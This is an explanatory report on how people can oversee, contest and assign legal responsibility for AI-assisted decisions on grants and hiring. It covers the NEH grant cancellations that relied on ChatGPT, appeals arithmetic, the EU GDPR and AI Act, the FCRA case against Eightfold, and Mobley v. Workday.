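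Under her reasoning, cancelling a grant for its viewpoint was unlawful whether or not ChatGPT had labelled the grant correctly. An audit of ChatGPT's answers would have found the errors about the Dutch house and the Boston Pops, but an overseer who corrected only those errors would still have approved the other unlawful cancellations.

### Thirteen months from the letters to the judgment

The people who lost their grants could not have spotted the errors from the letters. One version, which mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, said that the NEH was moving its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda" and that the grants failed to comply with the agreed terms.

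| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1–3 April 2025 | DOGE sends the letters |
| 1 and 12 May 2025 | Scholarly associations and authors file two lawsuits |
| July 2025 | The court suspends the cancellations while the case continues |
| 18 December 2025 | The court rules that the government's record, 27 documents, is incomplete |
| 23–30 January 2026 | Lawyers question Fox, Cavanaugh, Wolfson and McDonald under oath |
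| 6 March 2026 | The associations file for judgment and publish spreadsheets and transcripts |
| 7 May 2026 | The court gives judgment |

The 27 documents contained nothing about the use of ChatGPT or how anyone had chosen the grants. After the court insisted, the government produced about 3,700 more. Part of the record was already gone because officials had used the messaging app Signal with messages set to delete automatically. The judge declined to impose a penalty, finding no proof that the officials had meant to destroy evidence and noting that the plaintiffs had won without that evidence.

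Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft. According to the lawsuit, she had to take a year's leave to write it. The grant was due to run from May 2025 to the end of April 2026, and the judgment came a week after that period ended.

### What the court ordered

McMahon declared the mass cancellation unlawful on three grounds. It violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and DOGE had no legal authority to carry it out. She ordered the government to:

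- withdraw the cancellation letters and treat them as having no effect;
- leave the money alone, in the sense of not redirecting it because of the cancellation or on the same unlawful grounds;
- never cancel these grants again for the same or similar reasons;
- write to everyone affected to tell them about the judgment.

The order covers the whole group of grant holders, not just those who sued. A separate case in Oregon concerns grants to state humanities councils.

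She did not order the government to pay anyone, and her order does not settle who is owed what. Claims for money owed under a grant agreement belong in a different court, the Court of Federal Claims. The NEH can still end a grant on lawful grounds specific to that grant.

The July 2025 order had the same limit. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that it barred the agency from granting the money to others. This kept the money essentially "escrowed", in the words of the Authors Guild, so it could still be restored, which matters a great deal in a field where funds are soon spent. But the order gave recipients no money in the meantime, and in May 2026 the judge wrote that the plaintiffs were still without their grants. Some recipients had recovered part of the money another way. The museum in North Carolina got back about 70 percent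 of its award under the termination clause in its agreement, its director told Rogelberg.

In July 2025, the court had dismissed one part of the plaintiffs' case, their challenge to the wider dismantling of the agency. ACLS appealed in August, and in September the appeals court refused to speed up the appeal.

### Screening proposals before expert review

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, has piloted a more careful use of AI in its health research programme. Its software flags proposals for removal before expert review if they look too immature to compete. People check the flagged proposals before the foundation rejects any.

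This is the fourth rule in the earlier table, since a proposal fails only if the software and the people both judge it too weak. The people also have a narrow question to answer, and they are qualified to answer it. If the software misses a weak proposal, experts waste some hours on it before turning it down, so nobody loses a grant through that kind of error.

The error that matters most here is rejecting a good proposal because the software flagged it and a hurried checker agreed. Suppose a funder gets 500 proposals for 50 grants, the software flags 100, and the checkers agree to reject 80 of them. If a full review takes three experts two hours each, the funder saves 480 hours. To estimate how many good proposals were among the 80, it could send a random 20 of them for full review without telling the experts which ones had been rejected.

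If the experts fund none of the 20, that is only weak evidence of success. Only one proposal in ten wins a grant, so 20 ordinary proposals would all fail about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). The true success rate among the rejected proposals could still be as high as 14 percent. After five such rounds with no winners, the limit would fall to about 3 percent, and the funder could be fairly confident that few rejected proposals would have won grants. The funder would learn faster by comparing the experts' scores, which carry more information than yes-or-no decisions.

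Major public funders have mostly responded to AI by making rules for reviewers and applicants. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, largely to keep the applications confidential. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, gave its assessors similar instructions in September 2024. Since September 2025 the NIH has also refused applications that AI substantially developed, and has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year.

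These rules are sensible, but they would not have protected the humanities grants, because the NEH's reviewers had finished their work before anyone used ChatGPT, and the people who used it were not reviewers. To cover cases like this, a rule has to apply to the funder itself, and to decisions about ending grants as well as awarding them.

### Why errors in funding are hard to prove

An employer can at least compare a system's choices with how people later perform. A funder may wait five years for a book or a drug trial, and by then the software and most of the staff have changed. The funder also sees little of what rejected applicants would have done with the money. Some will finish their projects with a grant from someone else, but these are probably the stronger applicants, so their results are a poor guide to how the rest would have done.

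The AI can instead be tested against expert reviewers, but they often disagree with one another. In an experiment that Elizabeth Pier and colleagues published in 2018, 43 scientists reviewed 25 applications to the NIH. Two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different ones. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the experiment suggests that experts cannot reliably rank good applications, which is a reason to use AI screening only to identify the weakest. It doesn't show whether experts can recognise hopeless ones.

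Disagreement also limits what a test can show. Let *r* be the average correlation between two reviewers' scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The reliability of the average score from *k* reviewers is then

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0.2 and three people review each proposal, the reliability is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. Even an AI that perfectly predicted the average score of all qualified reviewers would then have a correlation of only √0.43, or about 0.65, with this panel's scores. With 12 reviewers, the correlation would be 0.87. So if an AI's scores differ from those of last year's panel, the funder can't tell from that alone which was wrong. If it trains the AI to copy the panel more closely, the AI will partly learn the tastes of those three reviewers.

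Reviewers may also disagree because they value different things. One might want to fund the most original scholarship, while another wants to put old newspapers online where schoolchildren can read them. Later outcomes can't settle this kind of disagreement, so someone with the authority to set the criterion has to do so publicly before the software applies it.

Congress had directed the NEH by law to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the cultures of minority and tribal communities. Under the question Fox gave ChatGPT, much of that work counted as a reason to cancel a grant. Anyone who compared the question with the law could have seen the conflict in a few minutes, before ChatGPT gave any answers.

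## How can rejected people find out about an error and challenge it?

After the US government cancelled their humanities grants, scholars learned about ChatGPT's part in the decision because a lawsuit forced officials to hand over their files. The scholars also knew what they had lost, whereas a job applicant who receives a two-line rejection usually has no idea whether anything went wrong.

Contestation is an affected person's challenge to the data, reasoning or result of a decision, and an appeal is its formal version. It can catch errors that an overseer can't see, because an applicant knows her own record better than anyone who reads her file. But she must first complete five steps, and each can fail.

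### Five steps from a rejection to an answer

A rejected applicant needs to know that AI had a part in the decision. Two applicants are suing Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal (Fortune, 2026). Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that many applicants don't know the company exists. One of the plaintiffs, Erin Kistler, applied to PayPal in December 2025 through a link that included "eightfold.ai/careers", which is easy to overlook.

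Some US states now require notice of AI use in hiring. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). But a notice that goes to all 1,000 applicants doesn't tell any of them whether AI decided their own case. The 240 people the recruiting agent dropped from its payroll search never applied, so they would probably get no notice.

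Next, she needs to see the data and the reasons. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold combines what applicants submit with information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and infers their attitudes and abilities from it. If the software has attached somebody else's profile to her name, she can't correct the error without seeing the data. "They’re not giving me any feedback, so I can’t address the issues," Kistler said, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in the National Law Review.

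A rejected applicant who knows the reasons for the decision still needs somewhere to send her objection. Many rejections come from an email address that accepts no replies. The employer may refer her to the software company, which may tell her that the employer made the decision. Public complaint lines can fail too. In New York City, three-quarters of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department.

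A rejected person's objection has to reach someone who can change the result, for example by reopening the job, rather than a help desk that can only apologise. From January 2027, California will require businesses to let people opt out of some automated decisions. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision.

Finally, people need an answer to their challenge while it can still change the outcome. *Class action accuses HR-Revolution of inaccurate employee background reporting* (Romero, 2026) describes a worker who alleges that a background report listed the same charges twice and that she had to leave her job the same day. Correcting the report a month later would not have kept her at work. An employer could wait five working days before making rejections final and accept challenges while the places are still open.

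If 55 percent of people get past each of these five steps, only about 5 percent get past them all (0.55⁵).

### Facts, judgments and advice for next time

Factual errors are the simplest to challenge. If the system misread the date on a certificate, the applicant can send a clear copy without having to persuade anyone that she was the best candidate. The employer must then rerun the selection step with the right date, because correcting the file alone leaves the old score in place.

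A judgment is harder to contest than a factual error, because no document settles it. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that Eightfold's software labels applicants as "team player" or "introvert". An applicant can't prove that she isn't an introvert the way she can prove that she has a degree. She may also reasonably object that introversion shouldn't matter for an accounting job. The reviewer therefore has to consider whether the evidence supports the label and whether the label belongs in the decision.

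An employer can also tell a rejected applicant what to change next time, for example "with one more year of payroll experience, you would have had an interview". Researchers call this algorithmic recourse. It may help her, but it relies on the system's data and criteria being correct. If either is wrong, the advice can lead her to work on her qualifications when the fault was in the system.

HRExaminer's *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?* describes a deaf employee of the software company Intuit who applied for a promotion, had an automated interview on the HireVue platform and did not get the job. The feedback advised her to give clearer answers and practise "active listening". The transcripts of her interview were garbled. Both companies have denied her allegations. If the allegations are true, she needed an accurate transcript or another form of interview, and following the advice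 would not have helped.

Correct advice can also fail when many people follow it and the number of places stays fixed. Suppose an employer selects the 100 applicants who score above 70, and their scores are spread evenly from 70 to 80. Another 200 applicants, spread evenly from 65 to 70, each hear that a certificate would add 5 points and bring them above 70. All 200 earn it, and everyone applies again.

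The 200 now score between 70 and 75. With 300 people above the old cut-off and only 100 places, the cut-off rises to 74. Of the 200, 40 get a place, and they displace 40 people whose scores were good enough the year before. The other 160 did what the employer told them and did not get a place. If the certificate takes 50 hours, those 160 people spent 8,000 hours on it in total. They may have learned something useful, and the employer may have a better group to choose from, but the promise that 5 points would be enough was false.

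Fonseca, Bell and colleagues simulated this kind of competition in *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), with new applicants arriving over time. Recourse stayed reliable in only a small set of the conditions they tried. An employer could give more honest advice by stating the odds, in this example by telling people that the certificate would raise their score by 5 points and that, if everyone near the cut-off earned it, about one in five of them would get a place.

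### What appeals find and whom they miss

Suppose that 5 percent of the 900 rejected applicants appeal, that suitable people are no more likely to appeal than others, and that every appeal reaches the reviewer from the earlier examples in time. She recognises 60 percent of suitable people and wrongly passes 10 percent of unsuitable ones.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rejected | 130 | 770 | 900 |
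| Appeal | 6.5 | 38.5 | 45 |
| Win the appeal | 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Through appeals, the reviewer finds about 4 of the 130 suitable people, or 3 percent. Half of the successful appeals come from people who don't meet the criteria. The reviewer may do better if appellants send her useful evidence, but even a perfect reviewer would find only the six or seven suitable people who appealed.

A random sample of 45 rejected applicants would contain just as many suitable people on average. Appeals let the applicant point to the mistake, but some people are much more willing to appeal than others. An applicant may stay silent because she is applying in her second language, has no time or fears that the employer will remember her as a troublemaker.

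This can reverse which group appears to be harmed most. Suppose 40 of the 130 suitable people belong to group A and 90 to group B, and 10 percent of people in A appeal but only 2 percent of those in B. On average, 4 suitable people from A and 1.8 from B appeal, and the reviewer finds 2.4 and 1.1 of them. Group A therefore gets more than twice as many corrections, although more than twice as many suitable people were turned away from group B. If the provider then retrains the system on successful appeals, most of the new examples will come from group A.

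Appeals also can't reveal which of the 100 places went to the 30 unsuitable people. Those people have no reason to complain, and a rejected applicant doesn't know who they are. If she wins her appeal, the employer learns that she was suitable but not which place, if any, should have been hers. Deciding what to give her is a separate problem, because the places may all be taken.

Appeals are more likely to expose a fault that affects many people. If the system misreads a blank right-to-work field for 20 of the 900, the chance that at least one of the 20 appeals is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The employer can then look for the other people affected, if the reviewer reports the cause instead of just fixing one file.

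People may not recognise such a fault on their own. In 2022 a coding error caused the credit agency Equifax to send lenders inaccurate credit scores for three weeks. A borrower who saw only her own score would have had little reason to suspect a general fault. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*.

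### Why a high reversal rate proves little

Private health insurance in the US has a similar appeals process and much better figures than hiring. Medicare Advantage insurers, whose private plans cover many older Americans, often require approval before treatment. The health research organisation KFF found that they refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 81.7 percent of the appealed refusals, fully or in part.

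The reversal rate of about four in five covers only the refusals that people appealed. Nobody appealed 88 percent of refusals, and the reversals amount to only about 10 percent of all refusals. If every reversal corrected an error and every refusal that survived an appeal was right, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 10 to 98 percent. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make that share lower than the reversal rate. Some reversals may also result from new paperwork rather than a mistake by the insurer.

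In the hiring example, the reviewer reverses 17 percent of the appealed rejections, and 14 percent of all rejected applicants are suitable. But only 30 of the 900 rejections, about 3 percent, result from error. Unlike an insurer, which can approve every treatment that meets its rules, an employer with 100 places has to reject at least 100 of the 200 suitable applicants even if it makes no errors.

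### Rights in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Automatic rejection of a job application is a standard example. An employer may still make such decisions if they are necessary for entering into a contract, if the applicant explicitly consents or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the applicant has the right to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. European data protection regulators accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to draw up a shortlist.

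The word "solely" leaves an obvious gap, because an employer could have a recruiter click "approve" on each rejection and argue that a person decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a low score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied the score. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to give the applicant a full explanation, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

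The same reasoning should apply to a provider whose scores employers nearly always follow. The Court didn't set a percentage, but a recruiter who follows a score nine times out of ten probably draws strongly on it, while one who departs from it almost half the time probably doesn't. An applicant would need the employer's records to find out how often her recruiter follows the scores.

A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what the person must be told. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If a company wants to protect a trade secret,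 it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know.

That kind of explanation suits a loan with a fixed pass mark better than a competition. An applicant ranked 140th for 100 places can learn how the system used her data and still not know why she lost, because the result also depends on the 139 people ranked above her. The employer could tell her the cut-off and her rank without identifying anyone else.

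Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about a person on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has the amended text.

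This right is wider than Article 22 because it applies even if a person made the final decision. It covers AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, but research grants and introductions to investors aren't on the list of high-risk uses. The right has applied since August 2026, but it may be hard to use before December 2027, when the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk start.

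Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation, but not to a new decision. Article 85 lets her complain to a regulator, but regulators use these complaints to police the market rather than settle individual cases. To challenge the decision, she would have to use what she learned from the explanation to bring a claim under another law, such as the GDPR or a ban on discrimination.

### The Fair Credit Reporting Act and *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*

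In the United States, the strongest right to correct an employer's information dates from 1970. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers more than credit. It also applies to companies that assemble or evaluate information about people's character or personal characteristics and sell the reports to employers. When an employer uses such a report, the Act sets out a sequence:

1. Before getting the report, the employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and obtain her permission.
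2. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer must give her a copy and a description of her rights.
3. If she disputes something, the reporting company must investigate, normally within 30 days, and correct any error.

She can therefore object before she is rejected. But the Act doesn't set how many days an employer must wait after sending the copy, so the employer may give the job to someone else before the investigation ends.

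Kistler and her co-plaintiff, Sruti Bhaumik, argue that Eightfold's software produces reports of this kind. They sued in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and the case later moved to federal court. They allege that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 for their likelihood of success, and that employers often discard low-scoring applicants before anyone reads their applications. Kistler has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, but PayPal didn't interview her for either of two jobs she applied for in December. She alleges that she received no separate notice, no copy of a report and no chance to dispute one.

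Eightfold denies the claims and says it uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software that employers use internally and is not a consumer reporting agency. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2024 guidance that the Act could cover algorithmic scores for hiring. The Trump administration withdrew that guidance in May 2025, as FindLaw notes, but this did not change the Act.

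On 4 August 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on Eightfold's request to dismiss the case. Epstein Becker Green reported about a month later that she had not ruled, and Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the request as undecided on 1 October. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The plaintiffs only have to prove that Eightfold produced consumer reports without following the required procedures, not that the software is biased or inaccurate. Damages for wilful violations run from $100 to $1,000 each, so the total could be large in a class action. A victory would give applicants notice and access, but the dispute process was designed for checking facts. An agency can check whether an applicant worked at a bank from 2019 to 2022, but it is much less clear how it would investigate her claim that she deserved a score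 of 4 instead of 2.5.

### Would openness help cheats, and who would pay?

Employers reasonably worry that if applicants learn the software looks for the phrase "stakeholder management", they will all write it, and the phrase will no longer distinguish anyone. But a criterion that people can meet by typing two words was never good evidence of ability. Applicants who know they will face a practical accounting test can prepare for it only by getting better at accounting. Secrecy also favours people who can pay a coach or have a friend at the company.

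Showing applicants their own data does very little to help anyone cheat, but detailed explanations are riskier. If 900 people each learn the smallest change that would have reversed their result, they could combine what they learned to reconstruct much of the scoring rule, then exploit it at every other employer that uses the same software. An employer could reduce this risk by giving fuller reasons only to those who appeal and keeping fraud checks secret, while still letting everyone check their data.

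The objection that appeals take too much time is stronger. At half an hour each, 45 appeals take 22.5 hours, or almost six hours for every suitable person found. In that time, the reviewer could read 450 rejected applications at three minutes each and find about 39 suitable people, ten times as many. An employer that wants to find as many suitable people as possible should therefore spend its first hours on routine checks. Appeals are still worth having because some errors, such as a garbled interview, don't show in the file, and because some people have reasons that nobody thought to ask about.

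The workload could also grow, since applicants can now use AI to write an appeal in seconds. If all 900 rejected applicants appealed, half-hour reviews would take staff 450 hours. The employer could ask each applicant to name the fact or evidence that the system got wrong, so that staff could correct simple mistakes in minutes and keep the half-hour reviews for disputed judgments. It could prevent many of these appeals by showing every applicant what the software has extracted from her application and letting her correct it before the scoring starts. This would take each applicant a few minutes, and the corrections would be made before anyone had been given a place.

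## Who is legally responsible for oversight and for errors?

Suppose screening software misread the date on an applicant's certificate, and she asks who is responsible. The provider says that its software only ranks people and that the employer decides whom to reject. The employer says that it bought a tested product and had a recruiter approve every rejection. The recruiter followed the company's procedure and had eight hours to review 900 rejections, or 32 seconds each.

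All three are partly right, so the applicant may find that nobody accepts responsibility. The law can deal with this by giving each of the three duties in advance, as the EU does. It can also make a company liable for discriminatory results however they came about, as much of US law does.

### Blaming the nearest person

The recruiter is the easiest of the three to blame because she approved the rejection. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that a person working with a complex automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the people in the car, whereas the person who takes the blame protects the system and the company behind it.

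Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Many early accounts blamed the operators, although their instruments had misled them. A recruiter who sees "certificate expired" on her screen, with no link to the certificate, is in much the same position.

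A reviewer can fairly be blamed for an error only if she could have prevented it. She needs the original documents, enough time to read them, training in how the system fails, and the power to change a result or stop the system without being punished for the delay. Even then she will miss some mistakes. The reviewer in the earlier examples misses 52 of the 130 suitable people who were rejected. Her employer can fairly blame her for approving files without opening them when she had time to do so. But the employer chose to rely on her review, so it should answer for the suitable people a conscientious reviewer would still miss.

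People who work with a machine can still be at fault, even if Elish is right. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was distracted by her phone. Federal investigators criticised the driver, and they also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

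The EU's AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias;
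- disregard, override or reverse an output;
- stop the system.

The provider must build some of these measures into the product where technically feasible, and may leave others to the deployer. In the certificate example, the provider could link each extracted date to the scanned page, tell employers how often the software misreads scans, and add a button that holds all pending rejections.

Article 26 requires an employer that deploys the system to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator.

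These duties fall on the two companies, not on the recruiter personally. If the provider knew that its software misread scanned dates and didn't warn anyone, it has probably failed in its duties. If the employer gave a trained recruiter 32 seconds per file, it will struggle to show that it gave her the necessary support. An employer can also become a provider under Article 25, for example by using a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants when the chatbot's maker didn't intend that use. It would then have both sets of duties.

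In *Better Together* (unrelated to the recruitment study of the same name), the KU Leuven legal scholars Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi conclude that this division of duties only partly supports fair decisions. Among other gaps, they find no rules on oversight by the organisation as a whole or on how long human oversight should last. They also note that giving oversight to named people makes it easier to assign liability, since nobody can hold an AI system liable. This is a reason to name an overseer, but it could also make her the crumple zone that Elish describes.

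A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms. The fine doesn't go to the applicant, and the Act doesn't set rules on compensation. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so an applicant seeking compensation would have to rely on data protection, discrimination or national liability law.

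### The delay to December 2027

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to recruitment systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026) press release.

The main argument for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as finished and the rest as still in development. Without the others, a provider could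 spend heavily on controls that a regulator later finds inadequate.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has delayed these demands without fixing the problem. Applicants could object to the delay itself, since for another 16 months the Act won't require employers to give anyone the training or authority to correct their screening software. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The delay therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption, although recruitment software that changes often may soon lose it.

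The missing standards justify the delay better for providers than for employers. A company that builds a screening system needs to know how regulators expect it to test the controls. An employer may need the provider's instructions, but it doesn't need a European standard to give recruiters more time, show them the original documents or let them stop a batch of rejections.

### Stronger rules for platform workers

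The EU's Platform Work Directive sets stricter rules for companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery and ride-hailing platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It doesn't cover ordinary recruitment or introductions to investors.

Under the directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must provide enough staff for effective oversight, with the training and authority to override the system. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job, which gives them one less reason to stay silent when they see a mistake.

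At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect people, with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or, if necessary, stop using it. Workers can also ask the platform to review a decision, and it must give them a reasoned reply within two weeks.

A person could still close accounts by clicking "approve" without reading anything, although the worker's right to a reasoned reply makes this riskier for the platform. The directive binds a private platform only through national law, so workers in a country that missed the deadline can't yet rely on it directly against the company.

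### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the United States, the leading case on who is legally responsible for AI screening is a proposed class action against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed it in 2023. He alleges that employers using Workday's platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). He and the other plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its technology assesses only job qualifications. No court has found that its software discriminated against anyone.

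The court first had to decide whether applicants could sue a software company under federal discrimination law, which applies to employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, among others. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because the complaint didn't support the claim that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that Workday could plausibly be an agent, since its customers had allegedly delegated their traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants to it, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so her ruling only allowed them to try to prove that Workday was an agent.

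If the theory succeeds, an applicant rejected by 100 employers that all used Workday's software could bring one case against Workday. The employers would still be liable for their own discrimination.

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a group of applicants aged 40 and over for the age-discrimination claim, which allowed the plaintiffs to notify others and invite them to join. Workday had argued that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers, but Lin found enough of a "unified policy" in the alleged use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). Preliminary certification is the more lenient of two steps. After the parties have exchanged evidence, the defendant typically asks the court to break up the group, and the court then looks more closely (Davis Wright Tremaine,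 2025).

On 22 June 2026 Lin let most of the claims Workday challenged proceed. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law didn't cover out-of-state applicants for jobs outside California. Lin held that it could, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She also let a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer pursue a claim that the software screened her out based on signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. Lin dismissed a separate claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

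The age claim rests partly on disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age-discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring such claims. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. A higher court could still reverse her.

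### Workday's case that its customers decide

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that customers choose whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, and that their own recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday says a court would therefore have to decide job by job whether it acted as an agent.

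Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the vast majority of those who joined. By its count, 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' statements had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. It says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

These are serious gaps if Workday has described the evidence fairly. Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers with and without the features. This argument is weaker because most applicants get one of these outcomes almost everywhere. If employers rejected 90 percent of older applicants without the AI and 95 percent with it, individual applicants' accounts would sound the same.

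Whether Workday's customers make the hiring decisions themselves depends on how they use the scores. One disputed tool, Candidate Skills Match, labels the fit between an applicant and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the court order on Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. A recruiter who reads every application and treats the label as one piece of evidence is making the decision herself, but one who opens only the applications labelled "strong" lets the software screen out the rest. This variation supports Workday's argument against treating the applicants as one large group, but it also means some employers may have delegated their decisions to the software.

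Workday says it rigorously tests its products to make sure they don't harm protected groups. The tests may well be good, but the applicants suing Workday can't check them. They asked for the bias-testing data, and in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that she found attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results.

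Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

### Federal policy and four states

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from cases like Mobley's. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and in September the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact. The order didn't repeal the statutes, so applicants can still sue. But they have to find the evidence without federal investigators, which makes state law more important.

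**California's** civil rights regulations have covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. They let a court consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. Separate privacy rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, but they apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A business can avoid them by having a person who knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

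Governor Gavin Newsom signed a third measure, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, but it doesn't cover hiring. Unions sponsored the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

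When an employer relies primarily on the system, SB 947 requires a human to corroborate the decision. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) page allows the reviewer to use the same data the system used, so the reviewer could miss errors in that data. For example, a manager who checks only a faulty clock's records could not tell that the 40 late arrivals it recorded were wrong. But if someone shows in a legal case that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system. Most laws put this burden of proof on the other side.

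**Colorado** replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law covers jobs but not research grants or introductions to investors. If AI influenced a rejection, the applicant can ask for "meaningful human review", which Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and understand the main factors behind the output. She must not "default to the system output".

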